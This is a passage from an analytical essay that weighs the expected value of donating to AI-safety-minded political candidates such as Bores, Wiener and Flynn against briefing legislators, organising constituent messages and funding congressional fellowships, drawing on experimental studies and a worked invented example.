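Neyman made a similar estimate for Scott Wiener in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025). He thought Wiener would be 70% as valuable as Bores in any given office, because Wiener might put housing ahead of AI, but 1.5 times as likely to reach higher office. He attributed half of Bores's value to the chance of higher office, so by this estimate Wiener's seat was worth 87.5% as much as Bores's (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.7).

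Wiener's chance of winning depended on whether Nancy Pelosi, who held the seat, would retire, and she had not said. Neyman gave Wiener a 45% chance if she retired and 10% if she didn't. With a 60% chance of retirement, that comes to about 30%. He concluded that a dollar given to Wiener did 75% as much good as a dollar given to Bores on the first day.

The original version left out what California would lose if Wiener gave up his last two years in the state Senate. Neyman later added a note calling this omission important, but thought that another almost cancelled it out. The original version also hadn't considered that if Wiener lost, he would stay in the state Senate with closer ties to the donors who had backed him.

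| Estimate | Share or chance | What it multiplies | Value of success | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, PPE graduate | 1/4,800 | £720 billion | £150 million per attempt | Not estimated |
| Snyder-Beattie, Flynn | 1/500 | $65 billion | $130 million | $500,000 |
| Anonymous supporter, Flynn | 1/1,740 | $3.2 trillion | $1.8 billion | About $360,000 |
| Neyman, Bores | 1/250 | 5 points of existential risk | 1 in 5,000 less risk | $85,000 |
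| Neyman, Wiener | 87.5% of Bores's | 5 points of existential risk | 1 in 5,700 less risk | About $94,000 if Pelosi retired |

All the values are before any discount for how well the money would be spent.

Pelosi did retire, and Wiener won her seat in November 2026 against Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Bores had lost in June. One win and one loss are unsurprising for two candidates who each had about a 30% chance, and these results don't show whether Neyman valued the seats correctly. Wiener's first few terms will provide some evidence on that.

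### Is there any basis for the chances?

The 1-in-500 chance for Flynn was not based on any count of what similar members had achieved. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* criticized his supporters for moving large sums of money without a basic public analysis of why Congress hadn't funded the plan. We can't estimate how much a champion would help without knowing why it wasn't funded.

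As a very rough check, McMahon, Nunn, Lugar, Frist, Kennedy and Burr each played a leading part in a major law on nuclear weapons or pandemics. Several thousand people have served in Congress since 1945, so these six are fewer than 1 in 500. Other members belong on the list too, and Flynn would have tried much harder than most to pass such a law. But all six were senators, most of the programmes cost far less than $65 billion, and some of the laws would probably have passed without them. So 1 in 500 is not absurd for a dedicated member's whole career, but 1 in 5,000 would be just as easy to defend.

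Stein-Perlman also criticized how people used the estimates. He thought individual donors had given Flynn about $900,000, mostly because prominent people in effective altruism were enthusiastic. One donor he had quoted replied that he had talked to the campaign and read about the district, but had never estimated how much a dollar would raise Flynn's chances. Others answered that a low chance of success is no objection if the success would be big enough, and that several people with experience in political data had considered early donations a good investment. Stein-Perlman agreed that giving was reasonable, but he wanted donors to check the numbers before following one another.

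People also tend to make these estimates for candidates they are excited about, so the published figures are probably too high on average, even when the person making them tries to be fair. Snyder-Beattie was Flynn's friend, and Neyman already admired Bores's work on the RAISE Act, though Neyman did ask readers to send him arguments against donating.

### Average influence and the missing replacement

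80,000 Hours and Flynn's anonymous supporter both divided a total among the people who influence it. This gives a politician's average influence, but a donor needs to know the marginal influence, which is what would change if somebody else held the seat. The two can be very different. If a bill passes easily, averaging gives each supporter a share of the credit, even though replacing any one of them would change nothing. Any Democratic senator could have stopped the Inflation Reduction Act, but averaging would give each of them only a share of the credit for it.

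80,000 Hours defended its method by arguing that we can treat one politician as having at least a proportional share of influence, even if we don't understand how politicians use it. The arithmetic of votes gives this some support, because a House member has a 1-in-435 chance of deciding a bill of unknown popularity, which is exactly a proportional share.

But an equal share describes the power of the seat, which goes to whoever wins. Andrea Salinas received the same $1.8 billion share of the budget that Flynn would have had. Suppose Flynn would have directed 10% of it to excellent projects, as his supporter assumed, and Salinas directs 4%. Electing Flynn would then have added 6%, or about $110 million, to those projects, rather than $180 million. If Salinas directs 9%, electing him would have added only $18 million.

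Neyman's 2% for Bores is about ten times an equal share for one of the 535 members of Congress, which would be about 0.2%. He justified the higher figure by suggesting that Bores might be the only member with any expertise in AI safety who made it a priority. That was too pessimistic about the other members. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts roughly 20 who take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, including Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, who are also worried about its safety. Still, few of the 20 have written a law on the subject, and a party may well defer on technical questions to a member who has.

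The 2% should also measure how much better Bores would have been than Micah Lasher, who won the seat and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. If Lasher makes Congress 1.5% better on AI, Bores would have added only 0.5 percentage points more, and the estimated reduction in existential risk falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000.

### Members who make things worse

A legislator who champions AI safety can also do harm. One commenter on Neyman's post about Bores worried that Bores might be worse than the average Democrat, because he had presented AI safety as good for innovation and welcomed public money for a new AI research centre. The commenter thought the best hope was for governments to ban frontier AI development until somebody could make it safe. In the commenter's view, an ordinary Democrat might go along with a ban if it became popular, but Bores might resist it out of conviction.

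Another reader replied that safety rules can help innovation, because companies racing each other may cause a disaster that ruins the industry, as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. This reply rebuts the charge that Bores's argument made no sense, but it doesn't address the worry about a ban. Whether Bores would have been harmful depends partly on whether a ban is a good idea, and people who worry about AI disagree about that.

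A champion can also do less obvious damage. A weak law may satisfy the public and make a stronger one harder to pass, and a party may stop looking for better advice once it has its own expert. A champion who disappoints is more likely to just vote like everybody else, which wastes the donors' money but does no other harm.

An average can hide the risk of harm. Suppose Bores had a 70% chance of making Congress 4% better on AI and a 30% chance of making it 3% worse. On average he would make it 1.9% better (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3), almost the same as Neyman's 2%. A donor might still want to learn more about his views before giving.

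### A worked example

Suppose Adams, the legislator in the earlier examples, is running for an open House seat and wants to create a national early-warning system for new viruses. The numbers here are invented and only show how such an estimate works. Her effect is how much she changes the chance that Congress creates the system, multiplied by the number of lives it would save.

The expected number of lives the system would save is the chance of a severe pandemic while it is running, times the deaths the pandemic would otherwise cause, times the share of those deaths the system would prevent. With the middle values in the table below, that is 10% × 3 million × 1%, or 3,000 lives. Congress has a 12% chance of creating the system with Adams in the seat and a 10% chance with the replacement, so her effect is 2% × 3,000, or 60 expected lives.

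The last column shows how the estimate of 60 lives changes if one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values. "Low" and "high" refer to the size of Adams's effect, so a replacement who would be good at passing the system counts as low.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Adams's effect in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with Adams | 10.2% | 12% | 20% | 6 to 300 |
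| Chance of passing with the replacement | 11.5% | 10% | 5% | 15 to 210 |
| Chance of a severe pandemic | 4% | 10% | 20% | 24 to 120 |
| Deaths without the system | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | 20 to 200 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 12 to 180 |

The chance of passing with Adams matters most, since varying it changes the answer by a factor of 50. Across that range, she adds between 0.2 and 10 percentage points, the figures that Flynn's two supporters gave for him. The answer is so sensitive because it depends on the small difference between the chances of passing with and without her. Lowering the chance with her from 12% to 10.2% removes 90% of her effect, and nobody can forecast a bill's prospects accurately enough to tell those two chances apart.

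Adams saves 9,000 lives if every input takes its high value. With every input at its low value, one more person dies than if her replacement had held the seat, because the replacement would have been more likely to get the system through. If a $1 million donation raises her chance of winning by 2 percentage points, it saves 1.2 lives with the middle values and 180 with the high ones.

Using the middle values also underestimates the effect if the high ones are reasonably likely. If Adams's effect is equally likely to be 6, 60 or 300 lives, the average is 122, about twice the middle figure. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should use the average. But most of that average comes from the most optimistic case, so it is only as reliable as the donor's reasons for believing that case could happen.

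To get the value of the seat, we would have to add up everything else Adams might change. Suppose she also favours a rule that would slow the approval of vaccines in an emergency and cause 10,000 deaths. If her support raises its chance of passing from 1% to 1.5%, the expected loss is 50 lives. Subtracting that from the 60 lives she is expected to save through the early-warning system leaves 10, so an estimate that covered only that system would make her look six times as valuable as she is.

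Different ranges would change which input matters most. A danger that could kill everyone would put thousands of times more lives at stake than in this example. Even a tiny effect on the odds would then change the expected number of deaths enormously, so the donor's most important judgement would be whether the candidate makes the danger smaller or larger.

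## Would informing the members already in office do more?

The money that might win one seat could instead pay people to brief sitting legislators, get constituents to contact them, or work in their offices. These methods can reach both parties and don't depend on winning an election. In experiments, good information has sometimes won legislators' support for uncontroversial bills. The experiments don't test the harder question of whether information can turn an indifferent member into a champion.

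### The case against running candidates

The 2022 essay that criticized Carrick Flynn's campaign argued partly that a movement running its own candidates would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists in the United States lived in districts where only a Democrat could win. Yet Democrats had controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency together for only four years since 2000, and had 60 Senate votes for only part of that time, so a cause usually needs Republican votes.

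The essay also uses an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who compares politics to a tug-of-war. Two teams pull against each other on a few familiar questions, such as taxes and abortion. Somebody who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance, because neither team is braced for it. Policy on disease surveillance might be changed this way. But a candidate has to join one of the teams and vote on every question, which gives opponents a reason to attack whatever the candidate cares about. The other party may also undo the candidate's laws when it takes power.

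Events since 2022 give this argument limited support. Flynn, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener all ran as Democrats, but Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton still took up AI testing and DNA screening. The essay did not object to individuals running for office, though, and it suggested that more people join congressional staffs.

Flynn's supporters replied that outsiders can supply expertise but can't make an issue a member's priority. The fate of the $65 billion pandemic plan supports their argument, since further briefings might have won more agreement in principle without making the plan a higher priority for Democrats.

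One reader of the essay pointed out that the case for seeking office may be much stronger in other countries. In Britain, a governing party with a majority can usually pass laws without the opposition, so a cause loses less by being close to that party, at least while the party is in power. In the Netherlands, a party needs only about 0.67% of the national vote to win a seat, and the Party for the Animals has held seats since 2006 without joining either large political bloc.

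### Briefing state legislators about bills

In a study of how legislators influence their officemates, Zelizer first tested whether briefings work. The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer chose four of the bills at random for each legislator. A staffer for the legislature's veterans caucus met each legislator alone and went through a one-page report on each of the four, covering its purpose, cost and effect on existing law. All 76 agreed to a meeting.

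Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points (standard error 2.2) is an increase of more than 60%, but small in absolute terms. The staffer gave 304 briefings on individual bills, so the whole effort added about 16 cosponsorships (304 × 0.054), or about one for each of the 16 bills. Ten of those bills never reached the floor, typically because they cost too much, which a briefing can't change.

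The briefings worked mainly on legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, and had little or no effect on those who rarely did. A briefer should therefore expect to mobilize likely supporters rather than win over opponents.

The briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. Among legislators who had not heard about the error from the staffer, 93% voted for the bill, and support was 17 points lower among those who had. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have withheld support because of a flaw that no longer existed. This is weak evidence, because it is a single bill that Zelizer picked out after the fact, but it suggests that a briefer can stop a bill as well as promote one, and can do harm by not following up.

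Conditions were unusually good for briefing legislators. None of the 579 registered lobbyists in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had recently abolished its joint committee on veterans. After the committee closed, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Pandemic prevention may be similarly short of informed advocates in many states, but AI isn't, since companies and safety groups both lobby on it.

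### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compared the caucus staffer with an outside advocate in the same legislature a year later. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there. Both gave the same information to legislators assigned to them at random. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer explained to them, 13.5% of those the advocate explained and 16.3% of those neither explained.

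However, the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated that the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate lowered it by 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). The gap of 5.2 points has a standard error of roughly 3.7, so it could easily be due to chance. It also comes from comparing just one staffer with one advocate. Zelizer recalls in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the first year's meetings himself, and the same staffer took part in the second year. Legislators may simply have found him more persuasive than the advocate.

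Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for education spending. Fewer than 4% did so in any group, and the lobbyists' research made no difference. These are weak tests of professional lobbying, because the lobbyists sent their research by email or post after others had largely settled the proposals. Someone who wants a pandemic provision in a bill would try to reach the committee's staff before they wrote the bill, and would keep in touch for years.

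Personal contact may matter a good deal. Grose and colleagues (2022), cited by Camp and colleagues, found that lobbying legislators' staff over a meal raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but lobbying staff at the capitol didn't work.

### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that information can change policy, rather than just cosponsorship, comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

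Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. A mayor's attendance at the session made a town 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Most invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised the likelihood by about 4 points (0.379 × 10), assuming it had no effect on mayors who stayed away. The 4-point figure is more useful for planning a similar programme.

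In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up lottery tickets to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies. Most officials then moved their estimates towards the results, though about a quarter did not change them.

The letters cost little, and mayors, unlike legislators, can act on what they learn without anyone else's vote. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked by bringing the letters to mayors' attention rather than by presenting evidence. That would matter little to someone briefing legislators on one neglected proposal, but more on a subject like AI regulation, where legislators hear many competing proposals.

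Politicians' interest in information also depends on its subject. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found that most state legislators did not care to learn what their constituents thought.

### Emails and calls from constituents

In experiments by Daniel Bergan, messages from constituents raised the chance of a favourable vote by 12 and 20 percentage points. Advocates often report these effects as 12% and 20%. A 20-point effect would raise support from 50% to 70%, whereas a 20% increase would raise it only to 60%.

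The larger figure comes from an experiment in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes how Bergan (2009) worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed its supporters' emails to only one group. The emails increased support in two important votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, puts the effect at 20 points, from about three emails per legislator.

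The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few legislators. If each group had 60 members and about half voted yes, the standard error would be about 9 points before any statistical adjustments. The true effect could then be anywhere from 2 to 38 points.

The 12-point figure comes from *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), a study of 148 Michigan legislators. A consulting firm phoned constituents and described a bill requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. If constituents agreed to ask their legislator to support the bill, the firm connected the call. Legislators in the treatment groups were due to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls each, and those in the control group none. More calls did not produce a larger effect.

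In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents about most bills that a few calls can be enough to influence a vote. He expects smaller effects on more prominent and polarized subjects. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Jeff Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, also concluded that constituents' messages had a substantial effect, while campaign contributions had no significant effect.

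Members of Congress are harder to reach this way, since each received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates the cost of changing the outcome of one vote, including volunteers' time, at a median of $440,000 (17,000 messages) in Michigan's legislature and $58 million (2.2 million messages) in Congress. These estimates assume smaller effects than the experiments found. But there was no experiment in Congress to draw on, so the estimate for Congress is based on the state figure, scaled up by population and doubled. Its 90% range is $4 million to $500 million.

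Eric Neyman estimates that winning Bores's seat would cost $8.5 million, far less than the $58 million for messages. The two are hard to compare directly because a member could work on a subject for years, while messages might change one vote that Congress has already scheduled. Most bills on catastrophic risks never get a vote, so a message campaign is more useful when a vote is close and imminent, as with the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

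### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has briefed more lawmakers than most groups have. It reported in May 2025 that in about half a year one employee had briefed more than 70 legislators, including MPs and members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its campaign statement, which refers to the risk of extinction from AI and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

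For a small organization, persuading that many politicians to back such a statement in public is a considerable achievement. It also makes the subject safer for the next politician to raise. But when the count passed 100, the government had still not introduced a bill. If Parliament does pass one, it will be hard to say how much the briefings contributed, because Labour, the governing party, had made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, before the briefings began.

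Even the signatures are hard to interpret. Legislators who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who don't reply, and some might have signed after reading an email. Signing takes little effort, much like cosponsoring a bill, and members of the Lords don't stand for election. ControlAI could learn more by inviting a random half of the remaining legislators to meetings first, then comparing how often the two halves asked ministers about AI or proposed amendments.

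The group also asks the public to write to their representatives. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the group's form letter expresses general concern about extinction and doesn't mention a particular bill. Bergan's experiments tested requests to vote yes on a specific measure, so their results may not apply to such a letter.

### What staff do

A US House member can employ 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the district. Aides meet lobbyists, draft bills and questions for hearings, and recommend how to vote. A single House aide may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology, and a junior aide may spend more than half the week on constituents' letters. Few aides therefore know a lot about viruses or AI. Committee staff specialize more, and they often influence a bill's wording more than most members do.

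British MPs typically have three to six staff, so one researcher can do much of an MP's policy work. If the MP becomes a minister, civil servants do most of that work instead. One researcher whose MP was promoted in his first week had very little to do for the rest of the year.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives*, tracked important aides who moved from one member's office to another's. Members linked by such a move were more alike than expected in how they voted and how effective they were at passing bills. They were also more alike than the same pairs were in other Congresses, so lasting similarities can't fully explain the result. The aides probably brought some of their skills and habits with them. However, a member already moving towards a colleague's views may be more likely to hire that colleague's staff.

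Still, an aide works within limits the member sets. She can put a well-written sewage-monitoring proposal on the member's desk, but she can't trade away a highway project for it, and the member can dismiss her if she pushes too hard for her own cause.

### Fellowships

Several organizations pay specialists to work in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a programme for scientists since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know about AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies. The organization recruits and trains the fellows, and the offices interview them and choose which to take. An office gets an expert without using its own budget, and some fellows stay on as regular staff.

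These fellowship programmes mostly report how many people they have placed and where the fellows went next. These figures show that fellowships start careers in policy, but not that they change laws. An office that asks for an AI fellow may already have planned to work on AI, so a better test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

Research on staff training suggests that fellowships meet a need but may not have a lasting effect. In a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Fong, Lowande and Rauh found that aides were more likely to learn how to oversee agencies if their jobs were secure, or if their party had just won the presidency, which gave them more chances to use the skill outside Congress. After a fellowship has paid for a year of expertise, the same incentives encourage the expert to leave.

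Some people object that fellowships give private funders influence over public policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through Horizon for fellows in offices that worked on AI. Critics said this drew Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to rules that might protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Horizon replied that offices choose their fellows and direct their work. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI helped fund a group of AI fellows at AAAS.

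Horizon has answered the charge that funders give fellows orders, but a funder can have influence without giving any. By choosing which subjects to pay for, it affects which experts an overstretched office can get for free. The companies' money has the same effect. Fellowships therefore still attract the kind of political attacks that the 2022 essay predicted for candidates, though an attack on a fellowship is less likely to reach voters. Publishing who pays for each fellow would help, as would having Congress fund more of its own experts.

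### Comparing members, staff and outside briefers

| | Elected member | Staff member or fellow | Outside briefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often millions of dollars in a contested primary, with a large chance of losing | Roughly one salary per office | One salary spread over dozens of offices |
| Durability | As long as voters re-elect the member | Often a year for a fellow, longer for regular staff | As long as funding lasts, but new members need new briefings |
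| Reach across parties | Belongs to one party and needs partners in the other | One office each, though a programme can serve both parties | Can meet both parties |
| Power to set priorities | Decides what to fight for | Can propose and prepare | Can only ask |

If a fellow costs $100,000 a year, the $8.5 million in Neyman's estimate for Bores's seat would pay for about eight fellows for ten years. Eight specialists in well-chosen offices of both parties would probably achieve more than one first-term House member in the minority, but less than a committee chair who had made the issue a priority. Most candidates never become chairs, however. The comparison assumes that eight suitable offices would take a fellow, and that the eighth fellow would be as useful as the first.

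Briefing members already in office can achieve part of what electing a different candidate would. In the earlier example, an early-warning system for viruses had a 12% chance of passing with Adams in the seat and a 10% chance with the replacement. If briefing the replacement raised that 10% to 11%, it would achieve half of what electing Adams would, and it would halve the benefit of electing her, provided she needed no briefing herself. Something like this may have happened in Oregon, where Andrea Salinas said after beating Flynn that she would welcome experts' advice, and later took over a DNA screening bill.

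Staff, by contrast, make a champion more valuable. In the invented example about Adams's budget request, expertise was worth 12 times as much if she had already made pandemics a priority. If a fellow can supply that expertise, placing the fellow in a champion's office is likewise worth much more than placing them in an indifferent member's. Fellowship programmes that want to reduce catastrophic risks should therefore care a lot about which offices take their fellows, even though strict matching by cause would strengthen the complaint about funders' influence.

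Outside briefers also need access, and campaign money seems to help them get it. Magee describes an experiment by Kalla and Broockman in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend if the request described the visitors as local donors rather than local constituents. A group that supports candidates may therefore get its briefers meetings with more senior officials, but it risks the partisan reputation that briefing was supposed to avoid.
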